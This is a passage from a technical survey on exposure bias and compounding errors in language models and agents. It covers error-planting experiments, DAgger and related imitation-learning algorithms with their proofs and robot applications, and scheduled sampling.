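The advantage was about 1% or less on automatic quality scores and did not grow. Human raters gave the continuations a quality score of 3.61 out of 5 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's text. The gap was larger for how well a continuation fitted its context, at about 0.12 points, but it was nearly the same after 20, 40 and 60 words.

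The automatic scores compare whole collections of text, so they could miss passages that are fluent but make no sense in context. For a stricter test, He and colleagues treated the 16-layer model as the true distribution and trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from it. They could then calculate exactly how far the small model's next-word probabilities were from the true ones. The distance was only 0–3% larger on the small model's own prefixes than on true ones. Shuffling the words of a true prefix raised it by almost 90%, so the measure could detect a bad prefix. When the model continued writing after a shuffled prefix, the damage faded, which He and colleagues called self-recovery. In the on-track/off-track chain, self-recovery corresponds to a substantial chance of getting back on track.

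A model can have a low exposure bias score and still produce bad text. For example, a model that ignores its prefix and picks words by overall frequency has no exposure bias, but its output is nonsense.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a measure based on the theory of compounding errors. Let $o$ be a reference model and $p$ the model under test. The loss on a prefix is the KL divergence from $o$ to $p$ for the next word. Let $\epsilon$ be the average loss on the reference's prefixes, and let $R(l)$ be the total loss over $l$ words on prefixes that $p$ wrote itself. The excess accumulated error is

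$$\%\text{ExAccErr}(l)=\frac{R(l)-l\epsilon}{l\epsilon}\times 100 .$$

If the loss is 0.1 per word on reference prefixes, the total loss over 200 words should be 20. If the total is 28 on the model's own prefixes, the excess loss is 40%.

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. Their reference was a GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia. From 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, the model wrote continuations that ran up to a total length of 512 tokens. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length, and its size depended heavily on the decoder:

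| Decoder | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The results also explain why perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, does not detect the build-up of errors. Perplexity is the average log loss on held-out text, expressed as a number of equally likely words. Every prefix in that calculation is correct, so perplexity depends on $\epsilon$ and contains no information about $R(l)$. Arora and colleagues found that log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average loss on correct prefixes, but only 0.40 with the loss per word on the model's own prefixes. GPT-2 has a respectable perplexity on Wikipedia text, yet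 with greedy decoding it repeatedly wrote the same sentence about a naval blockade.

The two measures are closely related. If both used the same distance, the excess accumulated error would be a weighted average of the percentage gaps at each position so far, which is what He and colleagues measured. So their gaps of 0–3% conflict with the 39% for plain sampling, and a gap that stays level conflicts with one that grows.

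The results probably differ partly because He and colleagues tried prefixes of at most about 100 words, so they could have missed a slow build-up over several hundred. They also used distances with a fixed maximum, whereas Arora and colleagues used KL divergence, which has no upper limit and can be very large if the model gives almost no probability to a word that is likely under the reference. A third difference favours He and colleagues. Their small model was trained on the reference's own text, so true prefixes were exactly its training states. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, so the Wikipedia prefixes that Arora and colleagues treated as correct were not typical of its training data.

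The figures in the table also include the effect of decoding. Every row uses the same model, with the same loss on correct prefixes, but switching from greedy decoding to plain sampling removes over a third of the excess. Arora and colleagues suggest that accumulated error causes the repetition. The repetition could instead cause the error, if greedy decoding gets into loops and the two models then disagree about how a loop should continue. For sampled text of up to about 100 words, the experiment by He and colleagues is cleaner, and the effect was small. Their results don't show what happens over 500 words or with greedy decoding.

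Both kinds of measure are still in use. *DistillLens* (2026) measures excess accumulated error in small models that learn from a larger one, using the larger model as the reference. *MemDLM* (2026) uses the ratio of the two losses for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over many rounds. With standard training, the ratio rose steeply towards the end of generation.

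### Planting errors in a model's history

In natural rollouts, errors and length increase together. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated them by editing the history. In their deliberately simple task, the model receives a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

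All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without step-by-step reasoning, the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100.

With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length alone. This gap shrank as models got bigger, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong answers. Bigger models did not reduce this second effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, and they report that it grew with model size.

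By contrast, Qwen3 reasoning models with thinking switched on, which write out their reasoning before each answer, were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text, or that it may help to leave the reasoning from earlier turns out of the history. Asking models to check their earlier totals did not reliably work.

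The first explanation raises a problem of definition, because any figure for exposure bias depends on the choice of expert. A transcript full of wrong sums is quite likely to continue with another wrong sum, so a perfect model of text would make mistakes too. Its excess accumulated error would be zero if the expert were the distribution of text itself, which contains mistakes at the same rate, but it would have a large exposure bias if the expert always did the arithmetic correctly. For most practical purposes, the expert should be whoever gives the right answer.

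*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports a similar test within single long answers. The model had to replace every letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). Each correct letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake doesn't change which later letters are correct. The researchers replaced correct letters with wrong ones, or wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model produce a later letter again. Mistakes still led to more mistakes. The share of correct letters in the whole answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten, and adding errors hurt more than removing them helped.

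Accuracy in that task also fell as the answer got longer, with 95% of the fall in the first 67 letters. Adjusting for earlier mistakes reduced the estimated fall only from 0.50 to 0.43. Amit and colleagues estimated the effect of length by regression rather than intervention, so this evidence is weaker. It suggests that length causes most of the early loss of accuracy, and that later accuracy depends more on the mistakes already in the answer.

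The immunity of reasoning models has turned out to be limited. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution to it, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. These are results on ten difficult problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
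| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% |

On 13 problems from the following year's competition, one wrong draft lowered accuracy even for the strongest models, by about six points for GPT-5 and about four for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, the solutions they wrote after a wrong draft were also closer in structure to that draft than solutions written without one.

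Qwen3 was unaffected in one study and badly affected in the other, probably because the tasks differ. In the running-total task, the thinking models did not look back at their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues made the model read a draft with a plausible wrong argument about the problem it had to solve. The drafts came from the best open models on each task, often not from the model under test, so the experiment measures sensitivity to wrong context in general. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved.

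### Long agent tasks

Agents often make errors that could start a drift. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a stronger model acting as judge found at least one error in 79% of the small model Qwen3-8B's runs on one benchmark of multi-turn tool use and in 96% on another. Qwen3-8B often failed to recover. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. The highest figure was for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

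Failed runs can make the effect of exposure bias look larger than it is, because hard tasks cause both more errors and more failures. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40% of ALFWorld runs without a failed action, but in only 7% of those where failed actions and their error messages took up at least 40% of the text. When they interrupted runs and inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house, success fell by 4 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, and the failed actions lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more. The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect from more than three added failures, but task difficulty probably explains much of the original 33-point gap.

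Wang and colleagues found that deleting two failed actions from the history raised success by 14 to 20 points. This apparently much bigger effect is hard to interpret because deletion also shortens the text, and they could try it only on runs that already contained two failures.

Those failed actions left the house as it was. In real use, a mistake often changes something, such as a booking or a database entry, so the damage also exists outside the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value and let one of the two models take over. When the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the right value, the share of the next few values that ended up correct fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake raised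 it to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length.

So an error in the history can be useful information. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by hiding old turns, but in their task a wrong total had no consequences outside the conversation. Pakhomov and colleagues did not measure how often such conflicts arise in practice. The conflicts don't seem to be rare, at least on this benchmark, since 393 of the 1,074 source runs in which the agent declared itself finished contained a wrong value that the agent's own records confirmed as entered.

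### What success rates alone cannot show

The easiest evidence to obtain is a curve of success against task length, and many people have tried to infer drift from it. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant failure rate per minute of human working time as a baseline. If errors compounded, the failure rate should rise as a task goes on. Later fits suggested that the rate falls instead, and Ord withdrew the constant rate in 2026.

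*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that these curves cannot settle the question, because differences between tasks can hide what happens within them. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 20% chance. At the first step, 10.5% of runs fail. By step 21, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and only 1.3% of surviving runs fail at that step. The overall failure rate falls sharply, although the rate within each task is constant. For the same reason, the curve can fall even when the failure rate rises within every task.

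Zhao also ran the same problem at two lengths and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, which used two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. Some of the difficulty of long tasks is therefore present before the model has made any mistake that could compound.

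Another competing explanation doesn't depend on earlier mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that on long repetitive tasks, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism (the part of the network that selects relevant input) add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their two-parameter formula fits the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions.

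### Testing a particular system

The most useful single test is to take a model's own rollout, correct the earlier steps, keep the length the same, and score the same later step again. Suppose that accuracy is 99% at step 1 and 80% at step 100, and that correcting the history raises the second figure to 95%. Then 15 of the 19 lost points are exposure bias, and the other 4 come from length or harder steps. Because both scores are for the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems cannot distort the comparison. Other changes to the input help to separate the remaining explanations:

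| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add neutral text to a correct history | Accuracy falls |
| Harder later steps | Give the same step early and late, with a correct history of equal length | Accuracy is the same in both places |
| Decoding | Change the decoder and keep the model | The excess error shrinks |
| Causal confusion | Change only the last action in the input | The next action changes with it, although it should not |
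| Damage outside the text | Repair the damage and describe the repair truthfully | Accuracy recovers, though correcting the text alone did not help |

None of these tests shows whether errors compound. To find out, the tester has to plant one error, let the model continue on its own, and score every later step against a matched rollout without the error. If the difference fades over a few steps, the model recovers, and how fast it fades gives an estimate of $r$, the chance of return in the on-track/off-track chain. If the difference persists or grows, the errors compound, and training on correct histories alone is unlikely to be enough.

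## Asking an expert to label the states the model reaches

Expert demonstrations leave out the states that a learner's own mistakes lead to. The most direct remedy is to run the learner, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right next step in each one. The learner then influences which states enter the training data, but the expert still labels them. In the lane-keeping example, the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, and the expert gives the steering angle that would bring the car back.

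DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It grew out of three earlier methods.

### SEARN, forward training and SMILe

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) presented SEARN, a method for tasks such as labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech. Its first policy reads the correct labels from the training data. In each round, the current policy labels the training sentences from left to right. At each word, the program tries every possible label, lets the current policy label the rest of the sentence, and counts the errors. It scores each label by how many more errors it leads to than the best label, then trains a classifier on these scores. At each step, the next policy uses the new classifier with a fixed probability and the old policy otherwise. After the last round, the program removes what is left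 of the first policy.

These costs measure the consequences of a mistake as well as the mistake itself, but computing them takes a lot of computation. A 20-word sentence with 40 possible labels per word needs 800 completions per round.

Ross and Bagnell proposed two alternatives in 2010. The first, forward training, learns a separate policy for each step, using states produced by the policies already learned for earlier steps. Each policy is therefore trained on the states it will be used on, so the recoverability bound applies to its training error. But a 1,000-step rollout needs 1,000 policies, and training cannot stop until all of them are learned.

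SMILe (stochastic mixing iterative learning) starts with the expert in full control and gradually replaces it. In round $n$, a new policy learns to imitate the expert on the states the current mixture reaches. It then takes over a share $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ of the decisions, which leaves the expert with $(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the expert still makes 12% of the decisions after 20 rounds. The guarantee requires an $\alpha$ of order $1/T^2$ and about $T^2\log T$ rounds, or tens of thousands of rounds for $T=100$. The finished policy also picks at random among all the learned policies at every step, including the poor early ones.

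### DAgger line by line

DAgger pools the data from all rounds instead of the policies. It starts with an empty data set $\mathcal D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$. Ross and colleagues then repeat five steps for rounds $i=1,\dots,N$:

1. Form the mixture $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step it executes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's action otherwise.
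2. Run $\pi_i$ for one or more rollouts of $T$ steps and record every state.
3. Ask the expert for its action in every recorded state, which gives $\mathcal D_i=\{(s,\pi^*(s))\}$.
4. Add $\mathcal D_i$ to $\mathcal D$.
5. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $\mathcal D$.

After the last round, they test the learned policies and keep the best one.

The first round usually has $\beta_1=1$, so it collects ordinary demonstrations and trains the first policy by plain imitation. After that, $\beta_i$ can drop to 0 immediately or decay, for example as $0.5^{\,i-1}$. Because $\beta_i$ controls only how often the expert acts instead of the model, the expert still labels every state when $\beta_i=0$.

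### Who is in control during a rollout

A small amount of expert control has a large effect on long rollouts. The learner takes all $T$ steps only if the expert takes none of them, which has probability $(1-\beta)^T$:

| Expert's share of steps ($\beta$) | $T=10$ | $T=100$ | $T=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

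Ross and colleagues use this to limit how far the mixture's states can differ from the learner's own:

$$\lVert d_{\pi_i}-d_{\hat\pi_i}\rVert_1\;\le\;2\left(1-(1-\beta_i)^T\right)\;\le\;2T\beta_i .$$

The left-hand side adds up the differences in how often each state occurs, and it cannot exceed 2. The last bound is therefore informative only when $\beta_i$ is below $1/T$. It is a worst case, since an expert step changes nothing if the learner would have done the same. But an expert who acts on 10% of steps has a chance to interrupt a drift about every ten steps, so long drifts may be rare in the data. If the program instead chose once per rollout who acts, the learner would take every step in a share $1-\beta$ of rollouts, however long they were.

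### The no-regret proof

The proof treats each round as a move in a repeated game. Let

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

be the average loss of a policy $\pi$ on the states of round $i$. The training program has to commit to $\hat\pi_i$ before it sees those states. Its regret is how much worse its choices do, on average, than the best single policy picked in hindsight:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi)\;\le\;\gamma_N .$$

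A method is no-regret if $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. Retraining on all past data has this property if the loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. Once the data set is large, new data then move the minimum only a little.

Suppose that the learner is in full control after the first round, whose effect on the average fades as $N$ grows. The states of round $i$ then come from $\hat\pi_i$ itself, so $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is that policy's loss on its own states, which is the loss that matters in use. The best of the $N$ policies does at least as well as their average. By the no-regret property, that average is at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest loss that any single policy achieves on the pooled data. So at least one learned policy has a loss of at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on its own states. Putting this into the recoverability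 bound gives

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

after a number of rounds of order $uT$, apart from logarithmic factors. If $u$ and $\epsilon_N$ stay fixed as rollouts get longer, the extra cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$.

If the expert keeps some control in later rounds, the proof adds a penalty of at most $2\ell_{\max}\min(1,T\beta_i)$ for round $i$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. With $\beta_i=0.5^{\,i-1}$, $T=100$ and 20 rounds, the average penalty can reach 86% of $\ell_{\max}$. The guarantee is therefore almost uninformative for runs as short as those in the original experiments.

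The proof also assumes strongly convex losses, which the linear models of 2011 had but deep networks do not. The expert has to label any state correctly. Some policy in the class must imitate the expert well on all the pooled states, including those that only bad early policies reached, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large. The version above also assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With only a few per round, the proof needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds.

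### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting, using linear models. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the learner steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off. A human player supplied the labels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Extra laps of plain demonstrations did not improve the learner's driving, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. SMILe's policy still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because its random choices were sometimes bad. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

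In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate future moves exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its play included no examples of getting past an obstacle from right up against it. A model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck in that position.

With DAgger, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage, out of 4,200 to 4,300, when $\beta_i=0.5^{\,i-1}$, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. The difference is under 2%, which is weak evidence that the expert's later help was useful. Ross and colleagues suggest that early policies without help got stuck and filled the data with near-copies of the same position. An occasional expert move freed Mario, so the data included that position but also covered more of the stage. Too much help slowed learning. With $\beta_i=0.9^{\,i-1}$,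 the expert was still making 14% of the moves in round 20, and the score was still rising when training ended.

The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words one letter at a time. A model that looked at each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with teacher forcing, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Training on predicted letters therefore helped slightly more than the extra input had. It also needed no live expert, because the correct next letter is the same whatever mistakes came before. (Scheduled sampling later relied on the same kind of free label for generated text, where it is less safe.)

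### Inference as a chain of predictions

Some kinds of statistical inference also need no extra labelling. *Learning Message-Passing Inference Machines for Structured Prediction* (Ross, Munoz and colleagues, 2011) applied DAgger to belief propagation, a method for labelling many related items at once, such as the points in a laser scan. Each point repeatedly sends its neighbours a message, which is a probability distribution over its own possible labels. A fixed formula usually calculates each message from the ones the point has received, but the paper used a learned classifier instead. A bad message becomes part of the input to the next prediction, so errors can spread as they do in a rollout.

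The target for every message is a probability of 1 on the point's true label, whatever messages the point received. When all points send at once, forward training can learn one classifier for each pass over the graph. When they send one after another, the chain of predictions gets longer with every point, so the researchers used DAgger to train one classifier for the whole chain. They ran the current classifier on the training scans, paired the messages it received with the true labels, added these pairs to the earlier ones, and retrained.

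| Training method or model | Laser scans | Surfaces in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 97.95% | 64.7% |
| Forward training, simpler messages | 98.07% | 63.8% |
| Back-propagation through the whole chain | 97.28% | 62.9% |
| Conditional random field (a standard graphical model) | 97.50% | 61.3% |
| Max-margin model with functional gradients | 98.46% | 60.3% |

The differences in accuracy are small, and DAgger was not the best method on the scans. It had a clearer advantage over back-propagation on a score that weights rare and common classes equally (0.82 against 0.65). Back-propagation worked well as a second stage, reaching 98.07% on the scans when it started from DAgger's solution.

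That method needs the true label of every hidden quantity in the training data. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Filter with Predictive State Inference Machines*, removed this requirement for filtering, which means estimating a hidden situation from the observations so far. They represent the estimate as a prediction of the next $k$ observations, $\hat m_t$. A learned function $F$ updates it with each new observation $y_t$:

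$$\hat m_{t+1}=F(\hat m_t,\,y_t).$$

The target for $\hat m_{t+1}$ is the $k$ observations that followed $y_t$, and every recording contains them. DAgger runs the current filter along the recordings, pairs each input the filter receives with these later observations, and retrains on the pooled pairs. The approach assumes that the distribution of the next $k$ observations contains all the information that the hidden state would.

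On sensor recordings of a robot arm assembling a power drill, a linear filter had an average squared error of 2.15 when trained with DAgger and 2.54 when trained with back-propagation from a random start. Two established methods for fitting such models gave errors of 2.39 and 2.87. On video of waves at a beach, the errors were 164 with DAgger, 269 with back-propagation, and 213 and 231 with the established methods.

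Recordings can supply the labels for a filter because its errors change only its own estimate, so the later observations remain valid targets. A robot's errors change the world, so old recordings no longer show what should happen next. Learned proposals have a similar problem. If a sampled path has drifted to position 6, training the proposal requires the correct distribution of next positions from 6, but the training data contain only the next position on the true path.

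### The cost of expert queries

Even when an expert is available, the labels may not be worth collecting. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), whose log-loss theorem removed the dependence on the horizon, also compared DAgger with plain imitation by the number of rollouts an expert labels. If the expert is in the model class, no method that queries the expert can improve on log-loss imitation in general without further assumptions about that class. This holds even in environments where recovery is easy.

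The comparison changes if each label has a price. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger that asks for one label per rollout, in a randomly chosen state, and updates the policy at once. With $N$ labels, its shortfall in reward is at most of order

$$\frac{u\,T\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

Suppose an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration, and the total reward of a rollout is at most $R$. The corresponding bound for plain imitation on the same budget is of order $RT\log|\Pi|/(CN)$. Interactive labels therefore have the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$. If a rollout can earn up to 100 points and one mistake loses at most 3, $R/u$ is about 33.

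Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated walking and running tasks with 1,000 steps each. On several tasks, the interactive method matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels, but the gains were smaller on the easier ones. The theory assumes a deterministic expert that the learner can copy exactly, and the experts in these tests were trained networks whose labels were consistent.

### Labels that people find hard to give

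People are less reliable at labeling these states. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. The pilot gave the correct commands with a joystick while the learner flew, but tended to steer too hard because the commands had no effect on the drone. The researchers therefore added a line to the video that showed roughly where each command would have sent the drone. To allow for reaction time, they let the pilot label a recording at a third of normal speed. They also let the pilot take over before a crash, so the data covered only fairly safe states.

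These fixes seem to have worked. After three rounds indoors, the pilot no longer had to intervene. In all, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 kilometres of flight.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports a worse result. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a group. Each gave 20 demonstrations by remote control, then gave 40 more and labelled 40 DAgger rollouts on half-speed video, in an order that varied between students. The robot succeeded about 60% of the time when trained on all 60 demonstrations, and about 40% when trained on the first 20 and the labelled rollouts.

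Laskey and colleagues then asked five of the students to label videos of their own demonstrations. The labels correlated with what the students had done at 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement. Bad labels may not explain the whole gap, because the DAgger rollouts also contained awkward positions that required more complicated movements.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) avoids this kind of labelling by letting the expert decide when to take over, and then act with full control and normal feedback. The drawback is that the data depend on when the expert steps in. After a takeover, the states increasingly come from the expert's driving, so the original proof does not directly apply.

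### DAgger on robots in 2025 and 2026

Many recent robot systems use takeovers of this kind. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies them to folding clothes, where small errors in gripping or aligning the cloth can accumulate. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes long rollouts in which control passes back and forth several times without a restart. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator of a robot hand can first move it back to a position it held in the last five seconds. Control then passes to the operator over two seconds so the hand does not jerk.

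Engineers have also changed how they pool the data. Corrections are scarce compared with the robot's own actions, and *FlowDAgger* (2026) warns that a policy trained on corrections alone overfits to the few states where a human stepped in. It therefore gives corrections a fixed share of every training batch and fills the rest with the robot's own behaviour. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) keeps complete rollouts, including the robot's actions, and trains a new policy from scratch each round. This treats any action the operator allowed as a correct label, which is reasonable only if operators notice most mistakes.

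Other work tries to make each correction easier to give or more useful. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets a person nudge the robot while its own policy keeps running. In *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot requests a correction if its network's estimate of the task phase stays uncertain, but not during a normal change between phases. With equal amounts of human control, this rule led to success rates of 84% and 78% on two tasks, compared with 62% and 52% for a rule that ignored the phases.

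In *RoboPrompt* (2026), the success rate on three tasks rose over successive rounds, and the robot needed about as much steering or less. But each round also added training data, so the rise is not evidence that corrections help more than the same amount of ordinary demonstration.

### Experts the learner cannot match

DAgger's advantage over plain imitation depends on how well the learner can copy the expert. Laskey and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random grid worlds with a perfect simulated expert. DAgger did better with a linear model, which could not represent the expert's policy. The two methods performed about equally with deep decision trees, which could represent that policy.

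A learner that cannot copy the expert can also get stuck on a worse policy, as Laskey and colleagues show with an example of three left-or-right choices. The learner can only choose "always left" or "always right". On average, "always left" disagrees with the expert at most 0.5 times per rollout, and "always right" disagrees once. Random noise sometimes pushes the expert onto the right-hand branch, where its choices are left, right, right. If more than three quarters of the first demonstrations take that branch, DAgger starts with "always right". Every new rollout then adds two labels for right and one for left, so DAgger never switches, even with unlimited data. Plain imitation would eventually find the better policy, "always left".

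This does not contradict the no-regret proof, because "always right" is the better policy on the states that DAgger collected. The chance of such a bad start falls exponentially with the number of initial demonstrations, and a more flexible model would avoid the problem.

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, even though some mistakes do more harm than others. Ross and Bagnell (2014) address this with AggreVaTe, which trains on costs instead of actions. The learner runs until a randomly chosen step and tries some action, and the expert then completes the rollout. The program records the total cost from that step on, and the next policy learns to choose actions with a low recorded cost. If an action sends a car over a cliff, the recorded cost is high even though the expert's later actions are easy to copy.

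This fix assumes that the learner could do about as well as the expert afterwards. Ross and Bagnell give an example with two roads to the same place, a short, narrow one between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road safely, so its recorded cost is lower. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on that road, AggreVaTe may still train the learner to take it, and the learner will eventually fall off. SEARN's costs would reflect the danger, because the learner's current policy, not the expert, completes each rollout. But those extra rollouts can be impractical in imitation learning, and Ross and Bagnell note that people who use SEARN usually substitute the expert's costs.

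## Feeding a model its own outputs without an expert

Most sequence data come without an expert who can label new states. A set of image captions contains the right next word after each human prefix, but not after the unusual prefixes that a partly trained model writes. Scheduled sampling trains on those prefixes anyway, by feeding the model some of its own words and keeping the original caption as the target.

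### Scheduled sampling

The method comes from Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each training sequence $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the program works from left to right and repeats three steps:

1. The model computes its next-word probabilities from the prefix built so far, $\tilde y_{1:t-1}$.
2. The program adds $-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde y_{1:t-1})$ to the loss. The target $y_t$ is always the word at position $t$ of the original sequence.
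3. The program flips a coin. With probability $\epsilon$ it appends the correct word $y_t$ to the prefix, and otherwise it appends a word that the model has picked.

With $\epsilon=1$ this is teacher forcing, and with $\epsilon=0$ the model writes the whole prefix. An untrained model picks words almost at random, so $\epsilon$ starts near 1 and falls during training. One schedule is $\epsilon_i=k/(k+e^{i/k})$ for training batch $i$. With $k=1{,}000$, the share of correct words in the prefix is 99% at batch 2,000, 50% at about batch 6,900, and 4% at batch 10,000.

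Training treats the words the model picks as fixed inputs, so it does not adjust those picks based on the errors they cause later. It also has to build each prefix one word at a time. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes this as the method's main drawback, because teacher forcing provides every prefix in advance, which lets a modern network process all positions at once.

Bengio and colleagues tested small recurrent networks on captioning and on labeling each short slice of a recording with a speech sound. Their captioning system won a 2015 competition.

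| Earlier words or labels in training | Caption score (CIDEr) | Speech error, given correct labels | Speech error, given its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 89.5 | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling | 92.1 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Scheduled, with random words instead of the model's | 90.9 | – | – |
| Always the model's own | 49.7 | 34.6% | 35.8% |

Random words gave about half of the gain in caption score, so part of the benefit did not depend on the model's particular mistakes. The gain in speech was larger. The same label usually lasts for many slices, so a network that always receives the correct previous label can do well by copying it, much like the driving network that kept braking. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the network trained only on its own labels "effectively ignores its own predictions" and relies on the audio instead.

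"Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks" also reports an experiment that flipped the coin once per caption, instead of once per word, to choose between feeding the model correct words and its own. The results were as poor as when the model was fed no correct words. The paper attributes this to errors that build up early in training, but the targets may also be at fault. Flipping the coin for every word keeps the prefix close to the original caption. When the model has written the whole prefix itself, the next word of the original may make no sense there.

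### The right word after a wrong one

Scheduled sampling uses the reference word at the same position as its training target, whatever the prefix contains, whereas DAgger has an expert label the state the learner has reached. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the model has left out the word "the", so its text is one word ahead of the reference, and scheduled sampling trains it to write "submit conference paper by by midnight".

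A dynamic oracle is a program that computes a better target from the model's partial output and the reference. It finds the completion that would score best on the chosen metric and uses the first word of that completion as the target. In the example, that word is "midnight".

For some metrics, the program can find the best completion exactly. Yang and colleagues give a rule for doing this when tagging names in text, where one tag marks the first word of a place name and another marks its later words. Suppose the model starts a place name one word too early. The reference has a "first word" tag at the next position, but copying it would start a second place name. The oracle instead gives a "later word" tag, which keeps a single name that partly matches the reference. BLEU, a word-overlap score for translation, depends on counts over the whole sentence, so the program only searches for a good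 completion.

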